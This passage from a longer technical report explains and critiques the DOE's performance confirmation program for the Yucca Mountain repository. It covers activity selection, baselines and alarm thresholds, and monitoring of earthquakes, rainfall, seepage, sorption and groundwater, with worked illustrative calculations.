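DOE repeated the check in 2007 and 2008 and reported the results in a February 2008 addendum to the plan. This time reviewers compared the activities with the sensitivity results of the model used in the application, and with a separate account of what each barrier was supposed to do. They concluded that the activities would provide information on the parameters with the greatest effect on risk and were sufficient to cover the features that gave the barriers their capability, and they again added no activities.

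### Blind spots in a model-based ranking

The performance assessment influenced almost every step of the selection. The specialists relied on its calculations when they judged sensitivity, its managers set the weights, and the later reviews compared the list with newer versions of the assessment. If DOE had left a corrosion process out of the model, that process would have had no calculated effect on dose, and measuring it would have had little chance of a high score. Whipple warned at the 2003 workshop that if a model is totally wrong, its sensitivity results are unreliable too.

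A strong barrier can also make the ones behind it look unimportant. According to the NRC, DOE considered the saturated zone relatively unimportant, but NRC staff disagreed. Timothy McCartin of the NRC pointed to neptunium, which tended to contribute most to the dose. Alluvium, the sand and gravel along part of the groundwater's path, might delay neptunium for anywhere from a few centuries to more than 100,000 years. That range matters little while the waste packages remain intact, but a great deal if they fail early. If early failure raised the neptunium test's sensitivity from 3 to 8 in the invented example above, the test's utility under the first pair of weights would rise from 3.8 to 7.4, moving it from last place to first.

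John Walton, a consultant to Nye County, where the mountain lies, warned that knowing less about an input can lower the projected peak dose. Suppose two runs of a model each produce a dose of 10 millirem in a single year and none in any other. If both peaks fall in the same year, the mean dose reaches 10. If DOE is less certain about an input and tries a wider range of values, the peaks may fall in different years, and the mean never exceeds 5. Walton stressed that this does not always happen, but he asked whether a manager would want to pay for better data on neptunium if the project benefited from not knowing. DOE's confidence criterion counters this incentive by giving poorly known parameters a higher score.

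Ignoring the model would also have been expensive. To get a permit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, its repository for defense waste in New Mexico, DOE agreed to measure the gases in every drum. By 2003 the repository held 40,000 drums, and average concentrations of the chemicals tested were below workplace limits. Whipple put the cost of characterizing the waste at about $3 billion and attributed much of it to chemical tests that mattered little to safety. John Garrick, chairman of the NRC's advisory committee, argued that DOE should be able to use a competent performance assessment to identify measurements that make no difference to the result and leave them out.

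The Department of Energy (DOE) has two answers to the charge that its ranking was circular. One is that it says it will periodically reassess its selection of activities as technical information and model results change, and may add or drop some. This works when new data have already changed the model, but it does little to address something nobody has modeled. Both completed reviews also used the performance assessment itself as the standard of comparison.

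DOE also answers that it included some activities because Subpart F requires them, regardless of their score. This is the better protection, because crews mapping a new drift record the faults they find whether or not the model includes them, and seal tests go ahead even if the model assumes that seals work. But the rule lists only broad kinds of measurement. It does not specifically require a test of how neptunium behaves in alluvium, for instance, and in 2003 managers moved laboratory tests of how radionuclides stick to alluvium out of the program.

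By November 2004 the list again included alluvium testing, as field tests with tracers. Bechtel SAIC says the few late additions were meant to reinforce compliance with the rule, which suggests that reviewers used their judgment to add items that the scoring had left out. At the workshop, Nye County's representatives wanted qualified people from outside DOE to take part in such reviews. Walton argued that work done entirely within one organization tends toward "group think" and produces fewer ideas.

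## Setting baselines and limits before measuring

After choosing the 20 activities, DOE had to decide which results from each would count as a surprise. It intended to record these decisions in test plans, at least one per activity. When it applied for a license in 2008, it had written three plans, covering construction effects, earthquakes and precipitation.

### What a test plan fixes in advance

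Bechtel SAIC divided the program into eight stages, four of which staff complete before installing any instruments. In those four, they choose the parameters, predict the results and set a baseline, set bounds, and decide both when a test is complete and how to treat a variance. They then build the test, collect and analyze data, and recommend corrections. The order matters because people who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to call it normal. For example, if DOE measured 12 liters of seepage before choosing a limit, it could set the limit at 15 liters so that the result fell within it.

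The U.S. Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application Safety Analysis Report* (2008) lists 20 items for a test plan to cover, including software, calibration and hazard controls. Seven matter most for judging a result. The right-hand column shows how Sandia National Laboratories' *Performance Confirmation Test Plan for Precipitation Monitoring* (2007) handled them. By then, Sandia was the federal laboratory leading the project's scientific work.

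| Item | What it settles | Precipitation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | What to measure | Rate and quantity of rain and snow |
| Baseline | The value the license relies on | Rainfall data behind the infiltration model |
| Expected range | Results that cause no concern | Uncertainty range of the model's rainfall parameters |
| Condition limit | Results that may challenge the safety case | None |
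| Frequency | How often to measure and review | Continuous recording, roughly monthly visits, yearly review |
| Sources of error | What could distort a reading | Mostly left to field procedures; funnels reduce evaporation and one heated gauge catches snow |
| Trend | What pattern needs a closer look | The lead scientist's judgment, with several wetter years in a row as an example |

In performance confirmation, "baseline" can mean either the original state of the site, as in Subpart F, or a prediction, such as how far a tunnel wall will move. DOE planned to take its first predictions for the long-term safety case from its model reports and the inputs to the performance assessment, and its first predictions for the rock and the tunnels from its design documents.

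The two thresholds also have different purposes. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Performance Confirmation Test Plan for Seismicity Monitoring* (2007), the expected range covers results that pose no problem, and any result outside it goes to DOE for evaluation. The condition limit marks results that could challenge the predicted performance, and any result beyond it also goes to the NRC. DOE can therefore evaluate unusual results early without having to notify the NRC of each one.

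### Earthquakes

Seismicity monitoring has two purposes: to check the earthquake forecast behind the design, and to tell staff when to inspect the tunnels. The forecast is a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis from 1998. Its main product is a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at the site will exceed each level of intensity. In simplified form, the yearly rate of shaking stronger than *a* is

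λ(a) = ν₁P₁(a) + ν₂P₂(a) + … + νₙPₙ(a),

where each ν is the number of earthquakes of one kind per year and each P is the chance that such an earthquake shakes the site harder than *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind occurs once in 500 years and that one in 20 of those earthquakes exceeds a given ground velocity. It adds one chance in 10,000 a year. If monitoring showed that these earthquakes occur twice as often, the contribution would double.

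The original analysis involved thousands of alternative hazard curves, and Sandia National Laboratories did not plan to repeat it whenever new data arrived. Instead, scientists at the University of Nevada, Reno, which runs the seismic network, would feed any apparent change in the earthquakes or the shaking into a few simple, representative models. If the hazard curve seemed likely to change significantly, they would send a special report to Sandia, which would consider whether to recommend redoing the full analysis. This is a good trigger because it converts a raw observation into the quantity the design depends on, and an unusual observation, such as a swarm of tiny earthquakes, may not change the curve.

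For tunnel inspections, the trigger is peak ground velocity, the highest speed the ground reaches during an earthquake, estimated at the depth of the repository. If it exceeds the limit in the test plan, staff walk through the accessible tunnels and inspect places studied during site characterization, places with unusual rock, and places where other activities have found signs of trouble. Sandia also wanted records of the shaking underground, because rock might fall in weaker shaking than the models predict, and engineers would need to know how strong the shaking had been to interpret the rockfall. The network had three stations in the exploratory tunnel, but the project removed two in 2007 when it closed the tunnel.

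A century of monitoring will probably not include the earthquakes that matter most. The design and performance analyses use shaking with an annual probability of about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, or less. Over 100 years, the chance of at least one such event is about 10 percent at 1 in 1,000 and 5 percent at 1 in 2,000. The program would therefore have to rely mainly on smaller earthquakes and on trends in their number, size and location.

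Those trends can be artifacts of a change in instruments. Starting in late 1995, a digital network replaced an older analog one and lowered the detection threshold near the mountain by about one magnitude unit. Earthquakes generally become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a simple count would have jumped even if nothing had changed in the ground. To avoid this error, analysts have to compare only earthquakes large enough for both networks to detect.

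### Movement of the tunnel walls

The earliest of the three plans was Bechtel SAIC's *Technical Work Plan for Construction Effects Monitoring* (2006). Digging a tunnel removes rock that had been carrying load, so the walls move slightly inward. Crews measure this movement with pins fixed to the walls and with extensometers, which record how far points in the rock shift. They also look for rockfalls and damaged supports. From the measured movement and a calculated or assumed load, engineers estimate the stiffness of the rock mass, including its fractures, and check whether it is in the expected range. The U.S. Department of Energy treated this stiffness as a key parameter because fractures largely determine how the whole rock mass responds, even though laboratory samples of intact tuff are strong.

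The textbook formula for a circular tunnel in elastic rock shows how the estimate works. If the stress is equal in all directions, the wall moves inward by

u = (1 + ν)pa / E,

where p is the stress, a is the tunnel's radius, E is the stiffness and ν here is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much the rock bulges sideways when squeezed. As an illustration, take a stress of 8 megapascals, a radius of 2.5 meters, a ratio of 0.25 and a stiffness of 10,000 megapascals. The wall should move 2.5 millimeters. If it moves 5 millimeters, the rock is half as stiff as predicted.

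If the crew installed the pins after the first millimeter of movement, they would record only 1.5 millimeters and infer too high a stiffness, almost 17,000 megapascals. If the true stress were 20 percent higher than assumed, their estimate would be about 17 percent too low. A range for stiffness is therefore of little use unless the plan also specifies when crews install the instruments and how engineers calculate the stress.

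DOE took the baseline from measurements in its exploratory tunnels and from design analyses. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff found the plan's values consistent with the calculations for the tunnel supports. Monitoring in each emplacement drift would stop when the waste arrived, so it would test the rock only at its natural temperature.

### A precipitation plan without condition limits

The precipitation plan is the most revealing of the three because it contains no condition limits. Sandia National Laboratories issued a first version in August 2007, which DOE's waste office accepted with conditions. In the November revision, Sandia rewrote the passages on limits and concluded that it could not set meaningful limits based on performance.

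Its reasoning starts from how the infiltration model uses rain. Earlier models took rainfall directly from records spanning several decades, while the newer one, MASSIF, uses a synthetic record. A random process determines which days are wet, with the chance of rain depending on the weather of preceding days, and then draws an amount for each wet day. Sandia fitted this process to data from ten weather stations and generated 1,000 years of daily rain for each of 40 sets of parameters per future climate. From each 1,000-year run it selected ten years, deliberately including rare and very wet ones, calculated infiltration for each, and averaged the results, weighted by probability.

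The synthetic record thus already includes years far wetter than any observed. One such year has a probability of one in 1,000 and brings a meter of rain, of which about 80 millimeters soaks in. That year adds only 0.08 millimeters (80 ÷ 1,000) to the long-term average. About 80 percent of average infiltration under the present climate comes from years that recur at least once a decade. Sandia inferred that even an extreme storm would be little evidence about long-term safety, so no particular reading could serve as a limit.

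This is a good argument against a limit on single wet years, but a much weaker one against any limit at all. If ordinary years supply most of the infiltration, then a lasting increase in ordinary rainfall is the change that DOE should most want to detect, and Sandia could have set a limit on the average over several decades. It did provide a less strict procedure, in which the lead scientist reviews the data each year and may recalculate the rainfall parameters if several years in a row are wetter than expected. If the new values fall outside the model's uncertainty range, Sandia updates the inputs and, depending on the project's priorities, may recalculate infiltration.

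"Several" is too vague to be a trigger. If each year were equally likely to be wetter or drier than expected, a century would contain about six separate runs of three or more wetter years by chance alone, and one or two runs of five or more.

Sandia's best defense for the missing limit at the surface is that rain falls far from the waste. Evaporation, soil and rock all reduce its effect, and DOE planned to monitor seepage into the tunnels separately. The omission would matter less if the limits on seepage were firm, but DOE had not yet written its plan for monitoring seepage.

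### How long a change in rainfall takes to show

The plan compares rainfall measured at six of the 29 stations at and near the mountain with the rainfall expected from the model. Five of the six supplied data to the model. Sandia had used the sixth, Site 8, to check the model near a stretch of tunnel where water had seeped in. The measured averages were higher than expected at all six.

| Station | Elevation (m) | Expected (mm a year) | Measured, 1994–2006 (mm a year) | Difference |
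|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1,144 | 156 | 200.9 | +29% |
| Site 2 | 1,478 | 176 | 198.5 | +13% |
| Site 3 | 1,278 | 195 | 223.8 | +15% |
| Site 6 | 1,315 | 196 | 225.3 | +15% |
| Site 8 | 1,123 | 150 | 198.1 | +32% |
| Site 9 | 839 | 99 | 116.0 | +17% |

Whether this is a warning depends on how much rainfall varies from year to year. If, for illustration, yearly totals have a standard deviation of 80 millimeters, years are independent, and the expected value is exact, the average of *n* years has a standard error of 80/√n, which is 22 millimeters for 13 years. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of more than two standard errors, here 44 millimeters, is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the six sites, only Sites 1 and 8 exceed that threshold, and only slightly.

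The six results together are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the same storms wet all the gauges. The period included two exceptionally wet spells. Site 3 received 183 millimeters in 23 days in 1998 and 174 millimeters in 55 days in early 2005, each most of a normal year's rain. The average also depends on the choice of data, and elsewhere in the plan it is 211 millimeters for Site 3 instead of 223.8.

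The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) estimated mean annual precipitation at about 190 to 300 millimeters across the present and future climates. This range is narrower than the 130 to 485 millimeters given earlier, apparently because it uses only the central estimate for each climate. DOE expected the present climate to continue while the repository was open, so a range that also covers future climates would make a poor test. Precipitation could rise drastically, from 190 to 290 millimeters, and still fall within it.

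A more realistic change would be a lasting shift of 20 millimeters. To find when it reaches two standard errors, set

2 × 80/√n = 20,

which gives √n = 8 and n = 64 years. Even then, chance would hide the shift about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, DOE would need about 130 years, longer than the 100 years it expected to keep the repository open. A shift of 40 millimeters would reach two standard errors in 16 years.

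This calculation is optimistic because it treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline were itself an average of 13 years with the same spread, its standard error would be 22 millimeters, so no amount of later measurement could bring a 20-millimeter shift to two standard errors. A short baseline record therefore limits how small a change a program can ever detect, and DOE cannot extend the record once conditions have changed.

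### The false alarm problem

Lower thresholds would reveal changes sooner, but they would also produce more false alarms. Suppose DOE compares 20 parameters with their baselines once a year for 100 years, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The expected number of false alarms is

20 × 100 × 0.05 = 100,

or about one a year. If the parameters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year is 64 percent. The real number would probably be higher, because each of the 20 activities covers several parameters.

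A test strict enough to raise few false alarms would miss many real changes. To expect only one false alarm in the century, DOE would have to reduce the error rate from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, which means waiting for a difference of about 3.5 standard errors instead of two. The 20-millimeter shift in rainfall would then take about 194 years to reach the threshold.

Requiring a second result before acting has fewer drawbacks. If DOE acted only when the same parameter was out of range in two consecutive years, and the years were independent, it could expect about five false alarms in a century. Wet and dry years can cluster, so the true number for rainfall might be higher. A one-year delay matters little for a slow change in groundwater, but it would be too long for a leak or an unstable tunnel.

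The two thresholds in the seismicity plan offer another solution. DOE can set the expected range by how rare a result is, and accept that staff will investigate some harmless readings. It can set the condition limit at the point where a result would matter to the repository's performance. Sandia National Laboratories expected some deviations over such a long program. After dozens of harmless alarms, staff may start to treat the next one as routine, which is another reason to write down in advance what they must do after each alarm.

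### Baselines taken from the models under test

DOE planned to derive most baselines from the same models that performance confirmation was supposed to check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff accepted this for each activity they reviewed. They reasoned that the program tests the assumptions, data and analyses in the application, so the baseline has to come from the application. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, because a measurement can contradict a model even if the baseline came from that model.

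The reply holds only if the prediction is narrow enough for measurements to contradict it. Sandia National Laboratories noted that the performance assessment's uncertainty range for rainfall was much wider than the range of observed values, and gave this as a reason for setting no limits. But the less modelers know about a parameter, the wider its range and the harder it is to contradict. Wide ranges are appropriate in a dose calculation, which has to allow for what DOE does not know. For monitoring, DOE also needs a narrower prediction of the conditions it expects in the next few decades.

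Records that don't depend on the performance assessment also help set baselines. DOE had a catalog of historical and recorded earthquakes within 300 kilometers of the site, and regional rainfall measurements going back to 1957. Bechtel SAIC had included rain chemistry in the precipitation plan in 2004, but Sandia dropped it because there was no such record for it at the site. Rain chemistry was also not an input to the models, so the license application contained nothing about it to confirm.

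A baseline can also fail if people stop trusting the records behind it. In 2005, newly disclosed e-mails from the US Geological Survey raised doubts about quality records for the infiltration work, and DOE later replaced the infiltration model. By November 2007, Sandia had found no adverse results downstream of the new model that differed appreciably from those of the earlier assessment, which had used a different infiltration model. This agreement is some evidence that the doubts did not greatly affect the safety case, but it cannot show that the earlier records were sound, because two models can give similar results for different reasons.

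Rain gauges could not have settled the matter either, because they measure the water that reaches the surface, not the small part that soaks in. To trust a baseline decades later, a reviewer needs the original data, proof of calibration and a record of who did the work, as well as the final number. DOE rebuilt the baseline before applying for its license, so it did not have to explain years of monitoring against the old one.

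### No baseline for the heated drift

When the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) applied, it had no established baseline for the three activities that would monitor the thermally accelerated drift and the rock around it. Its earlier heating tests had used electric heaters, and DOE said it especially lacked a baseline for conditions created by actual waste packages. For the nearby rock, it also lacked a baseline for layers other than the one it had tested.

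This gap is more serious than the missing limits for rain. The heated drift was the program's main chance to observe conditions like those after closure. Without a prediction, DOE could collect a century of temperatures and be unable to tell whether any were unexpected.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff accepted the gap because data on real packages could not exist before any waste arrived. DOE would build the baseline from its models, its earlier heater tests, and information about the heat output of the waste once it received the packages. The staff added that an applicant for construction authorization only has to describe the program, and that DOE had promised to finish each test plan before starting the test.

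The reply is sound about timing, since the heated drift would not operate until long after construction began. But DOE would have to measure the rock's original moisture and chemistry, and commit to numerical predictions, before loading waste packages into the drift. Once the packages began to warm the rock, anyone adjusting the model could see the results it was supposed to predict.

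## Measuring the rock and the groundwater

Seven of the 20 activities deal with the mountain's rock and groundwater, and DOE could begin all seven before any waste arrived. None had a test plan in 2008, so the methods were provisional. The table ranks the activities by how directly their results could contradict the safety case before closure.

| Activity | Assumption tested | Method and place | Duration | What a result can show before closure |
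|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsurface mapping | The layers, faults and fractures match the geologic model | Geologists map new tunnels and shafts | Until excavation ends | A mismatch, directly |
| Seepage monitoring | Most percolating water flows around the tunnels | Cameras and water samples in sealed alcoves; inspection of open tunnels | Site characterization to closure | Excess seepage, directly |
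| Subsurface water and rock testing | The model has the right percolation rates and fast paths | Laboratory analysis of water, rock and mineral coatings from underground | Site characterization through construction | A mismatch, inferred from chemistry |
| Unsaturated zone testing | Laboratory values for sorption hold in fractured rock | Tracer tests in two or more alcoves | Construction to early emplacement | Whether the values hold over short distances |
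| Saturated zone fault hydrology testing | The model represents faults correctly | Pumping and tracer tests in new boreholes at two sites | Phases of 1 to 3 years, from construction | How the tested faults behave |
| Saturated zone alluvium testing | Radionuclides move slowly through the alluvium | Tracer tests at the Alluvial Testing Complex, with laboratory tests | 1 to 3 years | How fast tracers move between nearby wells |
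| Saturated zone monitoring | Water levels and chemistry match the model, and wells contain no repository radionuclides | Samples from wells upstream, beneath and downstream | Site characterization to closure | Changes in the aquifer, but little about containment |

### Mapping new tunnels

The Department of Energy (DOE) built a three-dimensional model of the mountain's geology from surface maps, boreholes and its exploratory tunnels. The model interpolates between those points, and each new drift would test the interpolation. DOE planned to record fractures, faults, boundaries between rock layers, and lithophysae, which are cavities that gas left in the cooling tuff. For each fault, geologists would note the offset, the thickness and the material filling it.

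Mapping can immediately reveal a conflict with the safety case. Bechtel SAIC listed the absence of significant faults in the disposal area among the site's advantages, so a large fault across an emplacement drift would be a clear surprise. The flow models rely on the same geology, and DOE could rerun them with the fault included. But a map doesn't show whether a fault carries water. The permanent ground support would also be in place when geologists made the map, and it could hide parts of the rock.

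### Why water flows around a tunnel

Surface tension holds water in narrow spaces more strongly than in wide ones. The height of water that a gap can hold against gravity is roughly

h = 2γ / (ρgb),

where γ is the surface tension, ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is the width of the gap. A fracture 0.1 millimeters wide can hold about 15 centimeters of water, and a gap a hundred times narrower can hold about 15 meters. For a tunnel 5.5 meters wide, the height is practically zero. Water that reaches the ceiling of a tunnel in unsaturated rock therefore tends to stay in the rock and drain sideways around the opening. It drips only if enough water arrives to saturate the rock just above the ceiling and raise the water pressure there to that of the air in the tunnel. Hydrologists call this effect capillary diversion.

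*Seepage Model for PA Including Drift Collapse* identifies three key parameters: the percolation rate, the permeability of the fractures and a measure of capillary strength. Seepage increases with percolation and decreases with capillary strength. It also decreases with permeability, because water can drain sideways faster through more permeable fractures. The modelers also allowed for focusing, in which water from a wide area converges on a short stretch of tunnel. Percolation that averages 5 millimeters a year across the mountain could therefore be 50 millimeters in one place and almost none in another.

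Fractures can also carry water much faster than pores can. In a smooth, vertical fracture completely full of water, the average speed is

v = ρgb² / (12μ),

where μ is the viscosity of water. For a width of 0.1 millimeters, this is about 8 millimeters a second, fast enough to fall 300 meters in about 10 hours. Suppose instead that 5 millimeters of water a year moves through pores, and that water occupies a tenth of the rock's volume. The water then advances 50 millimeters a year and takes 6,000 years to cover the same distance. Real fractures are rough and often only partly filled, and water soaks from them into the surrounding rock, so the 10-hour figure is an extreme. But even a few connected fractures could carry some water down far ahead of the rest.

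The Department of Energy expected a softer layer above the repository, the Paintbrush nonwelded tuff, to reduce this risk. Water moves mainly through this layer's pores, which smooths out pulses from individual storms before they reach the fractured rock below.

### Looking for drips

For this program, DOE counted only dripping water as seepage, and excluded water that evaporates or runs down the wall as a film. Ventilation makes drips hard to find. If 5 millimeters of water a year fell on a drift 5.5 meters wide and 600 meters long, with no capillary diversion, about 45 liters would enter each day. If fans moved 15 cubic meters of air a second through the drift and all the water evaporated, each cubic meter of air would gain only 0.035 grams of moisture. Saturated air at 25°C holds about 23 grams per cubic meter, so even a complete failure of capillary diversion might escape notice in a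 ventilated drift.

For this reason, DOE planned to watch for seepage in unventilated alcoves, short side tunnels closed off by bulkheads. It had begun such monitoring during site characterization. The new alcoves would be on the air-intake side of the repository, where staff would use remote video cameras to look for drips and would collect any water for chemical analysis. Staff would also inspect open tunnels and measure the temperature, humidity and pressure of the ventilation air. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff noted that DOE could use these readings to estimate how much seepage had evaporated. The seepage monitoring also covers the heated drift, where DOE expected no seepage.

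More drips than the model's predicted range allows would contradict the model. A dry alcove is weaker evidence. If, for illustration, water drips at 10 percent of locations and each alcove samples one independent location, the chance that two alcoves both stay dry is 0.9², or 81 percent. DOE would need 29 alcoves for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one drip. An alcove may also stay dry for years because earlier ventilation dried the rock around it. A test plan should specify how many locations DOE will monitor and how it will decide that the rock has recovered from this drying.

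### The chemical record of past water flow

Water and minerals in the rock contain evidence of flow from long before anyone installed a camera. For subsurface water and rock testing, the Department of Energy planned to drill cores underground, extract the pore water and measure its dissolved ions, including chloride. Rain and dust bring chloride to the surface. Evaporation and plants remove water but leave most of the chloride behind, so the less water gets through, the saltier it is. If all the chloride eventually moves downward, the percolation rate is

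q = P × Cᵣ / Cₚ,

where P is precipitation, Cᵣ is the chloride concentration in rain, including the contribution from dust, and Cₚ is the concentration in pore water. With precipitation of 190 millimeters a year and illustrative concentrations of 0.5 milligrams per liter in rain and 19 in pore water, the result is 5 millimeters a year. If the rain actually contained 0.7 milligrams per liter, the result would be 7.

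The calculation therefore depends on rain chemistry, which Sandia had dropped from the precipitation plan in 2007. New rain measurements would only partly help, because the pore water may come from rain that fell centuries or millennia ago. The method is still useful for comparing locations, and samples from DOE's two exploratory tunnels showed that percolation varied from place to place.

Other substances can reveal paths that carry water down quickly. Nuclear weapons tests released tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and chlorine-36, whose reported presence in the exploratory tunnel was long disputed. If a sample from repository depth contains bomb-test tritium, and the crew did not contaminate it, some water must have travelled down from the surface within decades. DOE also planned to look for technetium-99 and iodine-129. If these substances are not detected in a sample, that shows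 only that recent water had not reached that spot in detectable amounts.

Mineral coatings in fractures preserve a longer record of percolation. Water flowing through a fracture can leave thin layers of minerals, whose ages and isotopes help scientists reconstruct past flow. Geologists would sample faults and fractures with unusually thick coatings, since thick coatings suggest heavy flow. This is a good way to search for fast paths, but averaging these samples would overstate percolation across the mountain.

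### How rock delays radionuclides

Below the drifts, the safety case depends partly on sorption, the tendency of dissolved atoms to attach to mineral surfaces. Scientists describe its strength with the sorption coefficient, Kd:

Kd = (amount attached to each gram of rock) / (amount dissolved in each milliliter of water).

A Kd of 5 milliliters per gram means that a gram of rock holds as much of the substance as 5 milliliters of the surrounding water. The value depends on the element, the rock and the chemistry of the water. If atoms attach and detach quickly, and in proportion to their concentration, they move more slowly than the water by the retardation factor

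R = 1 + ρKd / n,

where ρ is now the dry density of the rock or sediment and n is its porosity, the share of its volume that water fills. Take alluvium with a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimeter and a porosity of 0.3. If Kd is 5, then

R = 1 + (1.8 × 5) / 0.3 = 31.

If water takes 200 years to cross this stretch of alluvium, the substance takes 6,200 years. The next table repeats the calculation for other values. All the inputs are illustrative.

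| Kd (milliliters per gram) | Retardation factor | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 800 years |
| 5 | 31 | 6,200 years |
| 100 | 601 | About 120,000 years |

The benefit of a delay depends on how fast the substance decays. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so a delay of 800 years reduces it by a factor of more than 100 million. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of more than 2 million years. A delay of 120,000 years would postpone its arrival until well after the 10,000-year limit expires, but only about 4 percent of it would decay during that time.

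The Department of Energy expected the rock and alluvium below the repository to delay plutonium and neptunium by thousands of years. Technetium and iodine barely sorb, but DOE still expected delays of hundreds to thousands of years. One reason is matrix diffusion, which can slow even a substance with a Kd of zero. Dissolved atoms drift out of a fracture into nearly still water in the surrounding pores and later drift back.

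Kd is easiest to measure in a laboratory "batch" test, in which researchers shake rock and water together and measure how much of a substance remains dissolved. In the mountain, however, water in a fracture may pass most of the rock without touching it. DOE acknowledged that fractures are hard to sample and test in the laboratory, so it planned to test them in place.

### A tracer test, step by step

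A tracer is a substance that researchers add to water in order to follow its movement. DOE planned tracer tests for the unsaturated rock, the faults and the alluvium. The details differ, but a typical test between boreholes would follow these steps:

1. Geologists choose the location. In the alcoves, they use fracture maps to find representative rock. In the aquifer, they drill several boreholes and isolate sections of each with inflatable plugs called packers.
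2. Researchers find out which boreholes connect. In the alcoves, they inject air into one hole, measure the pressure in the others, and then release water. In the aquifer, they pump water from one section and watch the levels elsewhere. In the alluvium, they also check how much water leaks in from above or below.
3. They set up a flow between the holes. In the alcoves, they wet the fractures until the rock is locally saturated. In the aquifer, they pump from one borehole.
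4. They release at least two tracers together, one that hardly sorbs and one that sorbs strongly enough to arrive later.
5. They collect water at the receiving point and plot the concentration of each tracer over time. The plot is called a breakthrough curve.
6. They fit a transport model to the curves. The arrival of the nonsorbing tracer shows how fast the water moved, and the spread of its curve shows how much the flow paths differed. The extra delay of the sorbing tracer gives the retardation factor.
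7. They test the same tracers in the laboratory on the same kind of rock and compare the two Kd values.

Suppose that the nonsorbing tracer peaks after 10 days in alluvium like that in the example above, and the sorbing tracer after 40. The retardation factor is 4, and

Kd = (4 − 1) × 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.5.

If the laboratory value for this tracer is 5, the laboratory method has overstated sorption tenfold, and DOE would have reason to doubt the radionuclide values it measured the same way. If the two values agree, DOE has a stronger case for using laboratory data. To complete the argument, DOE planned further laboratory tests comparing tracers with radionuclides in alluvium.

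The Department of Energy (DOE) planned at least one test in each of two layers that would contain the drifts. Bechtel SAIC described these layers as a surrogate for the unsaturated rock below the repository, which is 215 to 365 meters thick and includes other layers. DOE had already studied the less fractured, nonwelded layers during site characterization. A test in saturated fractures forces water along paths that may normally carry little or none. The results would therefore be a fair check of sorption in fractured rock but a poor measure of natural travel times.

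### Faults and alluvium

Below the water table, the Department of Energy (DOE) represented the faulted and tilted volcanic rock as two weakly connected aquifers, each behaving like a uniform porous material. It had studied the lower aquifer at the C-Wells, three boreholes in rock that groundwater from the repository would probably cross. Researchers ran pumping tests in single boreholes and between boreholes, as well as a longer, large-scale test. The results helped DOE describe how this rock conducts water and carries dissolved substances, but they could not show how every fault in the area behaves. DOE had found that faults near the site can both block and channel water.

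For the new fault tests, DOE proposed drilling three boreholes in and across a major fault, such as the Solitario Canyon Fault, with similar tests at a second site downstream of the repository. Packers would isolate the rock on either side of the fault and the broken zone between them. Testing in several directions could show whether water moves more easily along the fault than across it. The results could contradict the model's treatment of the faults tested, though other faults might behave differently. DOE planned to draw the baseline from the model's assumptions and from published studies of similar faulted rock elsewhere, which may make it too broad for results from one fault to contradict.

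Farther along the flow path, groundwater passes from the volcanic rock into alluvium. The Alluvial Testing Complex is about 18 kilometers south of the mountain, roughly at the boundary where the dose limits apply. The earlier tests there gave DOE data on specific discharge, the volume of water that crosses each square meter of the aquifer in a year. DOE used the data to support estimates it had based on expert judgment and tests in tuff.

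The speed of groundwater depends on the rock's porosity as well as the specific discharge. At a specific discharge of 1 meter a year, water moves 5 meters a year through alluvium with a porosity of 20 percent, but 1,000 meters a year through rock in which open fractures make up 0.1 percent of the volume. This is why DOE expected radionuclides to slow down in the alluvium even without sorption.

Researchers pump during a tracer test because the groundwater moves slowly. At 5 meters a year, a nonsorbing tracer would need six years to travel between wells 30 meters apart, and a tracer with a retardation factor of 4 would need 24. Pumping lets researchers finish in the planned one to three years, but it gives tracers less time to sorb or diffuse into still water. DOE would also have to extrapolate from the short distance between wells to a path of many kilometers. More wells and repeated tests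 at different pumping rates would help. Nye County's *Test Plan 5.1* (2003) describes additional piezometers, narrow wells for measuring water pressure, that researchers could use to inject or detect tracers at the complex.

### Why clean wells reveal so little

The Department of Energy planned to monitor the saturated zone by sampling existing wells every year or two until closure. Shallow wells in the alluvium might need sampling every quarter at first to show seasonal changes. Staff would measure water levels, pH (acidity) and Eh (how oxidizing the water is), and send samples to a laboratory to test for radionuclides.

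DOE did not expect to find radionuclides from the repository in the groundwater, because the waste packages were unlikely to fail before closure and groundwater would take a long time to carry a leak to a distant well. Bechtel SAIC also thought the sampling would most likely find no elevated radionuclides, although it described the sampling as a way to evaluate "overall performance".

Clean samples from wells in the alluvium could not rule out a leak that had already happened. If a package began leaking in year 20 and even the fastest radionuclides took several centuries to reach the alluvium, wells there would still be clean in year 100. Wells beneath the repository could detect a leak earlier, because the radionuclides would only have to cross the unsaturated rock to reach the water table, but a narrow plume could still miss them.

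Clean wells are weak evidence that the long-term forecast is sound, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a regulator initially thinks the forecast is equally likely to be sound or badly wrong. If it is sound, the wells have a 99.9 percent chance of staying clean for a century; the other 0.1 percent allows for contamination from elsewhere. If it is badly wrong, the chance is still 98 percent, because groundwater moves slowly. A century of clean samples would raise the probability that the forecast is sound only from 50 to 50.5 percent, while a detection would lower it to about 5 percent.

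The small chance of such a detection is one good reason to sample. Monitoring could reveal a large and unexpectedly fast failure of both the engineered barriers and the ability of the rock below them to delay radionuclides. The Department of Energy's statement that monitoring would indirectly confirm the barriers' integrity and the rock's ability to delay radionuclides is less accurate.

DOE also wanted to detect radionuclides arriving from upstream, for example from past nuclear weapons tests. Without samples from upstream wells, it might not be able to tell this contamination from a leak at the repository.

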